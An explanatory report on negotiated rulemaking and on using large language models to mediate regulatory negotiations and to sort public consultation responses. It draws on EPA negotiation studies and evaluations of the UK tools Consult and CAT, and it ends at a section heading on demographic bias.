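# Using large language models to mediate regulatory negotiations between opposed stakeholders

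## How regulations are negotiated and where a language model can help

In regulatory negotiation, the parties that a rule will affect bargain over what it will require. The formal version in the United States is negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and representatives of the affected interests work with a neutral facilitator to agree on a proposed rule before the agency publishes it for comment. More often, agencies publish their own draft without bargaining and invite anyone to comment. Either way, the work is mostly reading and writing. Someone has to read the submissions, work out what each side wants and find wording that opposed parties can accept. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do some version of all these tasks. An AI mediator is a language model that helps parties reach agreement by questioning them, summarising their views,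 proposing trades or drafting shared text, but has no power to decide.

### Why the parties fight over a rule

Suppose an agency wants to cut the toxic fumes that leak from one type of industrial furnace. Plants now emit 100 units a day, and the agency is considering a limit of 40, starting in two years. The manufacturer asks for 70. An environmental group with members who live downwind asks for 20, immediately. The union's position is the most difficult, because its members breathe the fumes first but would lose their jobs if the company closed an old plant instead of refitting it.

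The usual procedure gives all parties reasons to exaggerate. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, wrote in *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982) that participants take extreme positions and withhold information from one another, and that many treat the proceeding as preparation for a later lawsuit. A manufacturer that could manage 45 has no reason to say so in a public comment, because the agency may treat 45 as an opening bid and the environmental group's lawyers can quote it in court.

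One real dispute like this concerned coke ovens, which bake coal into coke for ironmaking and leak carcinogenic smoke from their doors and lids. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in 1987 but never finished them, and in 1992 it tried negotiation. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Categories* (1992), the proposed rule that came out of the talks, lists committee members from steel companies, the United Steelworkers, the Natural Resources Defense Council, local anti-smog groups, state regulators and EPA.

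### Positions, interests and no-deal alternatives

A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason it wants it. In the furnace case the manufacturer's position is 70. Its interest might be that the furnaces are due for a rebuild in year five, when adding controls would cost a fraction of what it costs now. The environmental group's 20 might owe a good deal to distrust of the company's own measurements. A limit of 30 from year five, with independent daily monitoring from next month, could then suit both of them better than any number between 20 and 70 that starts in two years. Nobody finds that deal by haggling over the number. (American law uses the word differently: in the U.S. Code an "interest" is a group of parties with a similar point of view or a similar stake, so "the interests on the committee" are groups, not reasons.)

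The no-deal alternative is the best outcome a party expects if talks fail, for example by suing or lobbying. It sets the worst deal the party will accept. Say the manufacturer expects the agency to impose 40 if there is no agreement, which would cost the company $80 million. Its lawyers estimate a one-in-four chance that a court would strike down the rule, and a lawsuit costs $5 million. The expected cost of no deal is 0.75 × 80 + 5, or $65 million, and the company should refuse any agreement that costs more. If the lawyers are overconfident and put their chances at one in two, the expected cost falls to $45 million, and the company will reject deals costing between $45 million and $65 million that it would have been better off accepting.

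ACUS addressed this point three years later in its second *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1985), concluding that talks are unlikely to succeed unless every participant, including the agency, keeps believing that an agreement will be better than the rule it would otherwise get. In the coke oven case, Congress had already set a deadline for the rule in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and barred EPA from allowing more than 8 percent of a battery's oven doors to leak. The steel companies therefore could not hope for a laxer limit by holding out.

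The committee settled on door limits of 5.5 percent for short ovens and 6 percent for tall ones by the end of 1995, but these were averages over thirty readings, whereas Congress had written short-term limits. Much of the deal concerned other issues. EPA's fact sheet *Coke Oven NESHAP* (2016) reports that the industry agreed to pay for daily monitoring by the enforcement agency or an independent contractor, and to burn off gas that ovens had been venting raw, which would remove about 850 of 1,660 tonnes of emissions a year. The companies got flexibility, such as an alternative door standard for ovens with sheds over them. The fact sheet is the agency's account of its own success, so its praise deserves some skepticism, but the structure of the deal is still informative. EPA noted in the proposal that the parties had accepted the package as a whole and that some had probably given ground on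 one issue to gain it on another.

### The steps of negotiated rulemaking

The idea is usually credited to Philip Harter, an administrative law scholar who argued in 1982 that federal rulemaking suffered from a "malaise". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), Harter thought agencies and affected parties dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length, and proposed that they negotiate face to face. ACUS based its 1982 recommendation on Harter's report. Congress then included the recommendation's procedural steps in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, as ACUS recounts in *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017). Harter later facilitated the coke oven talks.

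The first step is convening. The agency may hire a neutral convener, who talks to the people the rule would affect and reports on whether a committee is feasible. In the furnace case, the convener would call the manufacturer, the union and the environmental group, and might well find a party nobody had thought of, such as small foundries that run the same furnace and have no trade association.

The agency then publishes a notice that lists the affected interests and the person it proposes to represent each. Anyone who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat on the committee. The Act limits the committee to 25 members unless the agency head finds that it needs more, and at least one member must represent the agency. ACUS had advised in 1982 that no interest should hold more than a third of the seats.

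The next step is to set ground rules. The Department of Education's *AHEAD Committee Protocols* (2025), for a committee on college accountability and job-training grants, are one example. A member may speak for up to three minutes at a time. The full committee meets in public, with a livestream where feasible, but any primary member can call a caucus, a closed meeting of some of the negotiators. Members may not withdraw their agreement once the committee has reached consensus. If the department then uses the agreed text, members and their organisations may not comment negatively on it.

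A committee can choose its own definition of consensus, though the Act's default is unanimous concurrence among the interests on the committee. The Education protocols require that nobody dissent, and they don't count abstaining as dissent. *Draft ELDTAC Ground Rules* (2015), from the trucking regulator FMCSA, allowed up to three negative votes. *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021), a briefing for Congress, cites a committee on access to air travel that allowed two negative votes in each issue area. These choices affect what members can trade. A union that gives way on the limit in return for job guarantees wants a single vote on the package, because separate votes would let the others accept its concession and then reject the guarantees.

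Drafting can come late. The coke oven committee resolved its main issues "conceptually" at a final session in October 1992 and reviewed the regulatory language only afterwards. Other committees argue over text from the start. In November 2025 the Department of Education's committee on student loans spent days on the definition of a "professional" degree, which determines who may borrow at the higher limits. *Consensus Reached*, Carrasco's report for an association of financial aid administrators, describes the last day. The department's analysis found over 2,000 doctoral programmes within the proposed subject codes, and requiring that a degree also lead to a licence cut that to roughly 650. Facilitators checked support by asking negotiators for a thumb up, or sideways if they were hesitant. Under Secretary Nicholas Kent told negotiators they did not have to love the definition, only "live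 with it", and spelled out the no-deal alternative, which was that the department would reconsider the definition without their input. All the thumbs went up except for one abstention, and the package of 17 proposals passed.

After the parties reach consensus, the agency still has to publish the text as a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version. The consensus does not legally bind the agency, and negotiation does not entitle the final rule to extra deference in court. According to Carey, few agencies now negotiate rules voluntarily. The Department of Education does so for student aid because Congress requires it to. Researchers still dispute whether the procedure saves time or reduces lawsuits.

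### Notice and comment, and consultation

Most rules are made without a committee. Under the notice-and-comment procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Governments outside the United States usually call the comparable process a consultation. They publish a proposal, often with a list of questions, and the public and organisations respond. A single written response under either system is a submission. The parties write to the agency and not to each other, so a furnace manufacturer can read an environmental group's comment but has no way to offer that group anything.

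The number of public comments varies enormously between proposals. The coke oven proposal drew 61, which one official could read in a week. The student loan proposal drew 80,793, according to the Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education Federal Student Loan Program Final Regulations* (2026). At two minutes each, those would take about 2,700 hours to read, well over a year of work for one person. The actual reading load was smaller, because the department grouped comments by section of the rule and by theme, and for write-in campaigns it posted one sample letter with a count. Both proposals had already been through a negotiating committee, so negotiating first does not spare the agency from handling comments afterward. ACUS suggested in 1982 that the negotiators should be able to review the comments too, in case they want to change their recommendations.

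### What a language model does

A language model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce different answers. An operator can reduce this randomness, but answers can still vary with the wording and order of the input, because the probabilities depend on everything in the passage so far. If someone rephrases the request or pastes in a union's submission ahead of a manufacturer's, the summary may open with jobs instead of costs. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models much better at following instructions but also gives them habits of tone and emphasis that none of the negotiating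 parties chose.

### Summariser, facilitator, drafter

As a summariser, the model reads submissions or transcripts and reports what is in them. It takes no part in the bargaining, but its omissions can still affect the result. Officials who can't read all 80,793 comments will know most of them only through the summary. If it leaves out the small foundries' objection, the agency won't weigh it and the negotiators won't think to offer the foundries a later deadline.

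A facilitator has more influence over how the talks go. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which supplies human facilitators to agencies, writes in *Negotiated Rulemaking* that they help settle who is on the committee, set up working groups, train members in negotiation, keep the schedule, mediate disputes and manage the final approval. A model could take on parts of this, especially the private questioning. It could ask the manufacturer in a caucus why year two is a problem, ask the environmental group what would make it trust the readings, and then suggest the trade. This can change which options the parties consider and what they believe about their no-deal alternatives. In the arithmetic above, a shift in the lawyers' odds was worth $20 million. The Act defines a facilitator as "a person who impartially aids" the discussions, so in a formal American committee a model would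 presumably work under a human facilitator. The Act also exempts a facilitator's personal notes from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't specify whether a model's log of a caucus counts as such notes, which would matter to a company deciding how frank to be with the model.

The drafter writes the text that the parties react to, and its influence is the easiest to see because the outcome is a version of that text. One licensing criterion excluded two-thirds of the potentially eligible degree programmes. In the furnace rule, adding "where feasible" to "shall install controls" changes the requirement, but a tired committee may not contest two words in a draft that otherwise looks fine. The parties can at least read the draft and object to it, whereas a reader of a summary cannot see what it left out.

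### Citizens and representatives

Most tests of AI mediation have involved members of the public giving their own opinions, or people playing roles in small invented disputes. A citizen in a discussion group can change their mind over an afternoon without explaining why to anyone, but the union's negotiator has to take the deal back to the workers at the old plant. The FMCSA draft rules explicitly required committee members to ensure that any agreement was acceptable to the organisation or caucus they represented. Those organisations may themselves be split, and ACUS warned in 1985 that a group which looks like a single constituency at the start can divide so badly during the talks that the committee needs new members. Any wording a model proposes therefore has to be acceptable to these organisations as well as to their negotiators.

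Representatives also have more reason to be guarded with a mediator, because admitting what they would accept may weaken their position later, and they or their allies can go to court. The day after the student loan committee reached consensus, a commenter on Carrasco's report asked why doctorates in physical therapy did not qualify as professional degrees. The final rule came out in May 2026. By the end of June a federal judge had blocked part of it, and students in nursing, physical therapy and several other fields became eligible for the higher loan limits, as ABC News reported in *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (2026).

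## Deciding whether a dispute suits an AI mediator

Many other negotiated rules have ended up in court, as the student loan rule did. Before adding an AI mediator, an agency should know how well such negotiations work with human facilitators alone. Most of the evidence on that comes from EPA negotiations in the 1980s and 1990s. These involved the right kind of parties, organised groups bargaining over a binding rule, but none used a language model, so any conclusions about models drawn from them are inferences.

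### Time and lawsuits

In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) found that federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings by the end of 1996. The agencies had abandoned 13 of them, and 19 were pending. The other 35 had led to final rules, out of more than 47,000 final rules issued in the period. EPA had finished 12, more than any other agency, so Coglianese used those to test whether negotiation led to faster rules and fewer lawsuits, as supporters had promised Congress.

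By Coglianese's count, the 12 negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days from EPA's notice that it intended to negotiate to the final rule. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had calculated an average of 1,108 days for 150 of EPA's more substantial rules. The apparent saving of three months may not be real. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system, which happens before any public notice. For four negotiated rules that both studies covered, Coglianese's later starting point made the average about four months shorter. EPA also had three unfinished negotiated rules, and issuing them all at the end of 1996 would have raised the average to 1,129 days. The coke oven rule was one of the quick ones, at 651 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party walked out of the talks.

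Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had relied on a widespread belief that 80 percent of EPA's rules were challenged in court. Coglianese traced the number to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, an EPA administrator, and found no analysis behind it. Court and agency records showed that 26 percent of all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991 were challenged, as were 35 percent of 220 significant rules under two major statutes. Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged.

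Twelve rules is a small sample. If negotiation made no difference and every rule had a 35 percent chance of a challenge, six or more of the 12 would still end up in court about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that negotiating causes lawsuits. It is evidence against the 20 percent rate that the Clinton administration's National Performance Review gave for negotiated rules, because at that rate six or more challenges would happen about one time in fifty.

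Some of the challengers had taken part in the negotiations. An asbestos trade association signed the committee's closing statement on asbestos in schools and then sued over the rule. In talks on wood furniture coatings, the committee agreed to list as "of potential concern" certain chemicals that the furniture industry was not using, and three chemical industry associations that had not taken part in the talks sued over the list.

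Philip Harter, whose 1982 report had launched the procedure, objected to Coglianese's counting method. Freeman and Langbein (2000) summarise his reply in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had treated an abandoned negotiation as a completed one, and that with consistent dates negotiation cut EPA's time by about 32 percent. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed, so the challengers may have been objecting to EPA's changes or to matters nobody had negotiated. The argument about court challenges has some support, since the American Water Works Association, a committee member, sued over a monitoring procedure that it said EPA had added after the proposal. But the furniture list was the committee's own work. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy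 of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all of Harter's criticisms and wrote that Harter had "disregarded basic standards for empirical research".

The argument is hard to settle because agencies don't choose rules for negotiation at random. If EPA picked the most contentious ones, a 50 percent challenge rate might be lower than those rules would have had without negotiation. Coglianese saw no sign that the negotiated rules were bound to take longer from the start, but Freeman and Langbein think those rules may well have been more contentious.

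### What the participants thought

Kerwin and Laura Langbein instead interviewed about 100 participants from eight EPA negotiations by phone, then put the same questions to about 50 from six ordinary rulemakings, matched for period, statute, subject and complexity. They did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures. Freeman and Langbein report that the negotiators gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and that they were more satisfied than participants in ordinary rulemaking even after adjusting for the type of issue and for how much each organisation gained. Sixty-two percent of the negotiators mentioned learning something new about the technical matters, the issues or the other parties' positions, compared with 17 percent of participants in ordinary rulemaking. Lawsuit rates were about the same for the two procedures.

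These results should be given less weight, partly because Langbein co-ran the survey and co-wrote the article recommending more negotiation. Coglianese pointed out that seven of the eight talks had succeeded, that only six of 101 interviews came from the one that failed, and that the researchers had dropped the farmworker talks because they had trouble locating people. The survey therefore mostly missed the people most likely to be bitter. Satisfied negotiators can also write a bad rule, and nobody in this exchange measured whether negotiation produced better rules. Two years later, Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that negotiated rulemaking appeared more responsive to participants but that its outcomes might be more unequal. This is less encouraging than the earlier article's view that poorer groups fared no worse in negotiation than elsewhere.

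### The conditions for negotiating, and what a model changes

According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), Harter's insight was that for some rules the main interest groups could all do better by bargaining. He never thought that most rules suited negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, set out the test that Congress wrote into law. The head of the agency must consider, among other things, whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee would negotiate in good faith and probably agree within a fixed time, and whether the agency has the resources and will use the result as the basis for its proposal. Scholars of the procedure add that there should be several issues to trade. In 1985, ACUS set the condition that everyone, including the agency, must expect to do better with a deal than without one. If a dispute fails these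 tests, the agency has other options, including notice and comment by itself, which ACUS advised in 2017 often works well for gathering documents and views from a wide range of people.

A model could interview 60 parties in an evening, far more than the 25 who normally sit on a committee, but it would not make them easier to satisfy. Under a unanimity rule, each extra member adds a veto. If every member independently has a 97 percent chance of accepting a given package, a committee of 25 has about a 47 percent chance of agreeing, and a committee of 60 has about a 16 percent chance. A model is better used to find missing parties. A convener could ask it to go through a draft and name the industries that each clause would affect. For a list of suspect chemicals, the companies that make them are an obvious answer, and someone could have contacted them before they sued.

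The number of issues matters because parties who disagree over a single figure have nothing to trade. Coglianese describes talks over a coal-fired power plant that was clouding the view at the Grand Canyon. EPA had proposed a 70 percent cut in sulphur emissions, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 percent, averaged over three hours. After two months the two sides settled on 90 percent averaged over a full year, which gave one side its percentage and the other some freedom in running the plant. A model can search for combinations like this and find issues that a party has missed. In talks about leaking chemical equipment, an EPA official knew that the industry was overlooking a problem with compressors, and the industry had to fix it later through a lawsuit. But more issues also make talks messier. In the Kerwin and Langbein survey, each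 additional issue or side per respondent lowered the overall rating by two points on the 11-point scale, so a model that produces forty possible trades could easily do harm.

A model would make a short deadline more realistic by speeding up reading and drafting. This matters because the National Performance Review warned that deadlines under two years could rule out negotiation. But much of the time goes to things other than reading and drafting. Rules sit untouched while agency staff deal with other work, and the union still has to take the furnace deal back to its members. If the agency sets no deadline, a model won't create the pressure to finish.

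The mediator also can't change a party's no-deal alternative. The Grand Canyon talks had a chance because EPA's proposal suited neither side, so both had a reason to look for something better. A model can help a party estimate its alternative more accurately, but this may prevent a deal if the party finds that its prospects in court are better than it thought. Outside the talks, AI might make the alternative more attractive. If cheaper legal work cut the cost of the furnace manufacturer's lawsuit from $5 million to $2 million, its expected cost without a deal would fall from $65 million to $62 million.

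A model also can't give negotiators the authority to commit their organizations. It can draft a negotiator's explanation to the members, but it can't cast their votes or stop a trade association from signing an agreement and then suing. The consensus doesn't bind the agency either.

### The case for using a model

The best reason to use an AI mediator is to reduce the time and money that negotiation takes. Participants in the Kerwin and Langbein survey reported spending anything from 40 to 40,000 staff hours on a negotiation. Time, money or aggravation accounted for 30 percent of negotiators' complaints, compared with 9 percent in ordinary rulemaking. In an early review of its own negotiations, EPA estimated that it had saved about half its usual spending on analysing data and answering comments, but it had spent heavily at the start and could not show a net saving. Much of that early work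 is reading, preparing and drafting, which a model does cheaply. Agencies already have some evidence of savings from using models to analyse consultations.

Poorer groups stand to gain the most from an AI mediator. Freeman and Langbein report that big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and gathering information, while states spent $2,260, though spending varied so widely that the differences were not statistically significant. Environmental groups put about half of their available resources into a negotiation, compared with 26 percent for participants overall. None of their representatives said they had all the information they needed, compared with 70 percent of business responses. Some small groups would have preferred an ordinary rulemaking but felt they had to take part in the negotiation.

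A model could serve as a technical assistant to everyone in such a group. The owner of a small foundry could ask what a proposed test method measures, ask again in simpler terms, and have a first draft of an objection by the next morning. A human facilitator has no time to do that for everyone. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service describes 2023 talks on student debt relief with more than 16 negotiators and over 1,000 people watching online. This equal attention is a good reason to use a model, though experiments with AI mediators have so far mostly involved much simpler disputes. The argument that a model would save time is weaker, for the reasons above.

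### The case against

Parties with more money can also get more out of AI. A company that can afford $432,000 of research can buy a better model, give it private plant data, pay engineers to check its answers and rehearse against simulated opponents. A free model shared by the whole committee would help the foundry owner understand the draft but might leave the foundry just as far behind the manufacturer. If the agency pays for a shared model, it should also pay for some independent expert time for the groups that have none.

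Losing contact between the parties may do more harm. When negotiators said where they had learned something, 45 percent of the answers named the other participants, nearly four times as many as named EPA. Private conversations outside the formal sessions also helped. Of 82 responses about what these conversations had achieved, 44 percent mentioned settling an issue in full or in part, and only two reported that nothing was achieved. Schuck and Kochevar likewise think negotiation is most valuable where the parties are likely to build rapport. If the manufacturer and the union each spend the week talking to a model, they may get a tidier draft but understand each other less. This is a good reason to limit models to helping the parties prepare for meetings, but not to exclude models altogether.

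Confidentiality also matters. When negotiators explained why they had lacked information, the most common reason, at 31 percent, was that someone had it and did not share it. A trusted mediator can sometimes obtain such information in private. With a model, trust depends partly on how the operator sets it up. If both parties share one conversation, the manufacturer's admission that it could manage 45 can influence or even appear in an answer to the environmental group. The operator should give each party a separate session and pass on only the wording that the party has approved. Even then, a proposal suspiciously close to 45, such as 46, can reveal the admission, as it could if a human mediator made it.

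A model's log also poses a risk because it is more complete than a facilitator's notes, may be stored on a software company's servers, and may not be covered by the freedom-of-information exemption. Until the parties agree in writing on who can read the logs and when the operator deletes them, a sensible lawyer will tell clients not to type anything that would hurt their case in court.

Who runs the model matters just as much. The agency is the obvious host, but it is also a party to the negotiation, and its representative on the committee has the same rights and responsibilities as other members. When Kerwin and Langbein asked participants what had counted as consensus, 45 percent of those in ordinary rulemakings answered "what EPA wanted", but nobody in negotiated rulemakings did. A mediator that runs on the agency's servers and follows its staff's instructions could lead negotiators to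 see consensus that way too. An AI company with a stake in the rule, such as a rule on data-centre emissions, would be an even worse host.

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act sensibly lets a committee reject the agency's nominee for facilitator, and it bars anyone who represents the agency on substantive issues from facilitating. A committee could likewise insist on approving an AI mediator's model, instructions and host, and on letting every party read the instructions. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service is one plausible host, since it already supplies mediators and meeting software.

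### Choosing by kind of dispute

On this evidence, a model is worth trying as an assistant to a human facilitator when a dispute already suits negotiation, but it will rarely make an unsuitable dispute negotiable. Disputes over quantities are the most promising. In the survey, participants rated the process about a point higher when the main issue was the level, timing or measurement of a standard than when it was compliance.

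Factual disputes are also manageable. The respondents reported that the parties resolved nearly 80 percent of issues through negotiation or by presenting objective data. A model can explain the data but should not supply it, because it can state a wrong figure confidently. Most commentators think deeply held values are poorly suited to bargaining, and Coglianese cites the farmworker rule as a case where talks could not resolve the underlying conflict.

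An AI mediator also helps any party that wants to prolong the talks, because it makes each new round of proposals almost free. At 8 percent interest, putting off an $80 million bill for a year is worth about $6 million to the furnace manufacturer.

Most real disputes mix these kinds, so an agency should apply the table to each issue separately.

| Kind of dispute | Should the parties negotiate? | Where a model helps | When to leave it out |
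|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over quantities, such as an emission limit and its start date | Yes, if there are several issues to trade and every party expects to gain | Asking about priorities, comparing packages, drafting text | One party expects to get its number from the agency or a court |
| Disputed facts, such as how much a furnace leaks | Yes, if the parties can agree on who will measure and how | Explaining technical reports, showing where studies disagree | The answer needs a new measurement or an expert's judgement |
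| Conflicts of value, such as whether any exposure of workers is acceptable | Seldom on the value itself, sometimes on monitoring, timing or compensation | Stating each side's view in terms it accepts, picking out the issues that the parties can trade | Vague wording would hide a choice that the agency has to make openly |
| Disputes that one side wants to prolong | Only with a fixed date after which the agency proposes its own rule | Helping the agency read the record and draft that rule | New proposals give the delaying party an excuse for another round |

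## Sorting submissions into themes

Someone has to read what the parties send to the agency, whether or not they negotiate. The best-documented attempts to use language models for this work are two British government tools. The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult for use across government. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) for the department's own consultations, which number about 55 a year.

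Both tools work in two stages. Theme generation lists the themes that occur in the answers to a question, and theme mapping marks which themes each answer contains. The result is a grid with a row for every answer and a column for every theme. Officials can use it to count how often a theme comes up or to find every answer that contains it. All the published trials involved people writing to the government, so none shows how well the tools would work with parties bargaining with each other.

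### How the tools work

DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official transparency record from May 2025, describes the sorting process, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. The model first expands the consultation question with background on the government's proposal. It then labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal and lists the topics in each batch of answers with the same label. Further prompts merge duplicate topics and reword them neutrally, so "the deadline is far too soon" might become "start date". Finally, the model assigns topics to every answer and gives a reason for its choice.

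The neutral wording of the themes could mislead a mediator. In the furnace case, the manufacturer and the environmental group both oppose a limit of 40 starting in two years. Consult could label both as disagreeing and map both to "emission limit" and "start date", which would make the two most opposed submissions look identical. Anyone planning talks from the grid would want themes with a direction, such as "start later" and "start sooner".

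Officials approve the themes before mapping begins. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how this worked in the first live trial, a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Policy officials read Consult's proposed themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and a few sample answers for each theme. They discussed what to merge, split, add or reword, an engineer updated the list, and they repeated the process until everyone was content. For example, they split a theme covering all protected characteristics into one for each. The officials found the process exhausting and said that each round was as hard as the last. They also worried about getting the themes perfect because they could not edit them after sign-off.

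CAT follows a similar sequence with more repetition. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), it runs Google's Gemini models over the same answers several times, each time in a different random order, which reduces the effect of order on the result. Another set of prompts merges the resulting lists of themes. CAT also produces a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of the answers and correct both lists, which takes one to five hours per 100 answers.

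For the mapping, CAT gives each answer to several models and assigns a theme only if most of them choose it. If three models each made mistakes independently on 10 percent of decisions, the majority would be wrong on about 3 percent. Models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, though the department found that voting improved the results. It also hoped to use the models' probabilities to flag doubtful decisions. This failed because the probabilities were close to certainty on every decision it tested, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong.

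### Scoring a match

The evaluations score the mapping with F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. Both of the incubator's full reports use the same example. Consult maps themes A and B to an answer, and a human reviewer maps A, B and C. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, here 2 out of 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

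F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The evaluators calculate this for each answer and average the results. If Consult and the reviewer agree exactly on the next answer, that answer scores 1 and the average is 0.9.

Whether an F1 score of 0.8 is good enough depends on which themes the tool missed. Suppose a small foundry writes that the limit is too strict (A), that the start date is too early (B), and that the official test method gives false readings on furnaces of its size (C). The agency has already heard A and B from everyone else. F1 gives all themes equal weight, so a tool that finds only A and B scores 0.8 on this comment even though it misses the only new point.

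### Consult's trials

In an early test of Consult in 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions from a past consultation, and a senior adviser's labels were treated as correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the two advisers. Consult took three minutes to do what took the advisers six hours. The advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

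The Scottish trial covered more than 2,000 responses. Six reviewers divided the answers between them, looked at the themes Consult had assigned to each one, and changed those they disagreed with. They left 60 percent of the answers unchanged, and the average F1 score was 0.76. Makinson and colleagues play down the differences a little too much when they say that the ranking of the themes hardly changed. In the question they chose as an illustration, Consult put theme A ahead of theme B by 318 to 277, while the reviewers put B ahead by 329 to 250.

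A bigger problem was that Consult rarely flagged points outside the list. Consult and the reviewers could both mark an answer "Other" if it raised a theme that was not on the list. The reviewers did this 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". So Consult had recorded a fair number of people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had given one that was not on the list. Some of the 793 were slips, or a way of recording general hostility. The reviewers also realised later that Consult's longer list had contained most of the missing themes before they trimmed it. But the mapping stage is unlikely to recover a theme once it has dropped off the list, which is especially bad for minority views.

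The next trial was much larger, with over 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult's agreement with two groups of reviewers scored 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups' agreement with each other scored 0.74.

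The third evaluation on a live exercise, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered the Department for Work and Pensions' plan to reform health and disability benefits. In total, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately corrected Consult's mapping of 1,000 answers per question, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked up to 5,000 answers per question, and Consult scored 0.816 against that reviewer. The incubator concluded that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. But the two scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between them, so Consult may have scored higher because the list of themes had improved.

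In the same evaluation, the incubator ran Consult on answers from a campaign website, where it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The incubator calls these findings encouraging but does not explain the increase. Because the score nearly doubled between rounds, it seems to depend heavily on who is checking or which themes they have been given.

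### When reviewers see the answer first

In all three live trials, reviewers started from Consult's answer. People who see a suggestion before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Leaving a tick in place takes no effort, and a plausible theme is easy to accept even if the reviewer would not have thought of it. The median time per answer was 23 seconds in the Scottish trial and 19 in the benefits trial, which left little time to look for anything missing.

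Starting from Consult's answer also distorts the comparison between people. Two editors who correct the same draft will usually each end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is poor. *Insights*, the incubator's page of evaluations, reports that the two groups in the water commission evaluation left 64 and 69 percent of Consult's answers unchanged, and that at least one group did so for 83 percent. Both groups must therefore have left the same 50 percent or so unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). According to the press release, the groups agreed exactly on 55 percent of answers. So in about ten out of eleven cases where the groups agreed, both had accepted Consult's answer. They may have been right to accept it, but their agreement is not an independent benchmark.

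Of the two developers, only the Department for Transport has published a proper blind evaluation, in which human reviewers give their own answers before seeing the model's. The mapping test covered 11 questions and about 9,100 answers, and CAT's F1 score was 0.75. In live pilots, where researchers corrected CAT's labels on 720 answers to seven questions, the score was 0.93. Theme generation shows a similar gap. In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or about 75 percent. In the live pilots, which covered 32 questions, it found 90 percent of the themes that officials finally approved.

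The two tests used different questions, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.93 is not a reliable measure of the anchoring effect. Three of the blind questions came from a real call for ideas on transport, and crowd workers had answered the other eight for research. The live mapping questions were about booking driving tests, except for one from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. Some questions are easier to sort than others, and scores within the blind test alone ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

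Even so, anchoring probably explains some of the gap. CAT's precision in the blind test was 0.71, because it assigned many themes that people working alone had not. In the live pilots it was 0.96, so reviewers who could see CAT's themes removed very few of them. The department's own researchers also agreed more when they could see each other's coding. When two of them coded 50 answers separately, their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. On two other questions from the same call for ideas, each reviewed a tenth of the other's finished coding, and kappa was 0.99.

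On the eight crowd-worker questions, CAT agreed with the human coders slightly more than they agreed with each other. So the claim that CAT matches human experts is well supported where the humans were crowd workers. The one direct comparison with government researchers coding a real consultation blind went against the claim. CAT's kappa with a human was only 0.60 on that question, though the comparison covered just 50 answers.

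The blind mapping test also gave CAT a list of themes written by people. In practice, a tool has to map the themes that officials keep from its own list, and it can't map a theme it missed. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment, involving some of CAT's developers, in which models mapped their own themes and the best F1 score was 0.45. Results should be much better when officials correct the list first. An agency could measure the remaining error with little effort by having reviewers label a few hundred answers before they see the tool's labels.

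### Tests for demographic bias

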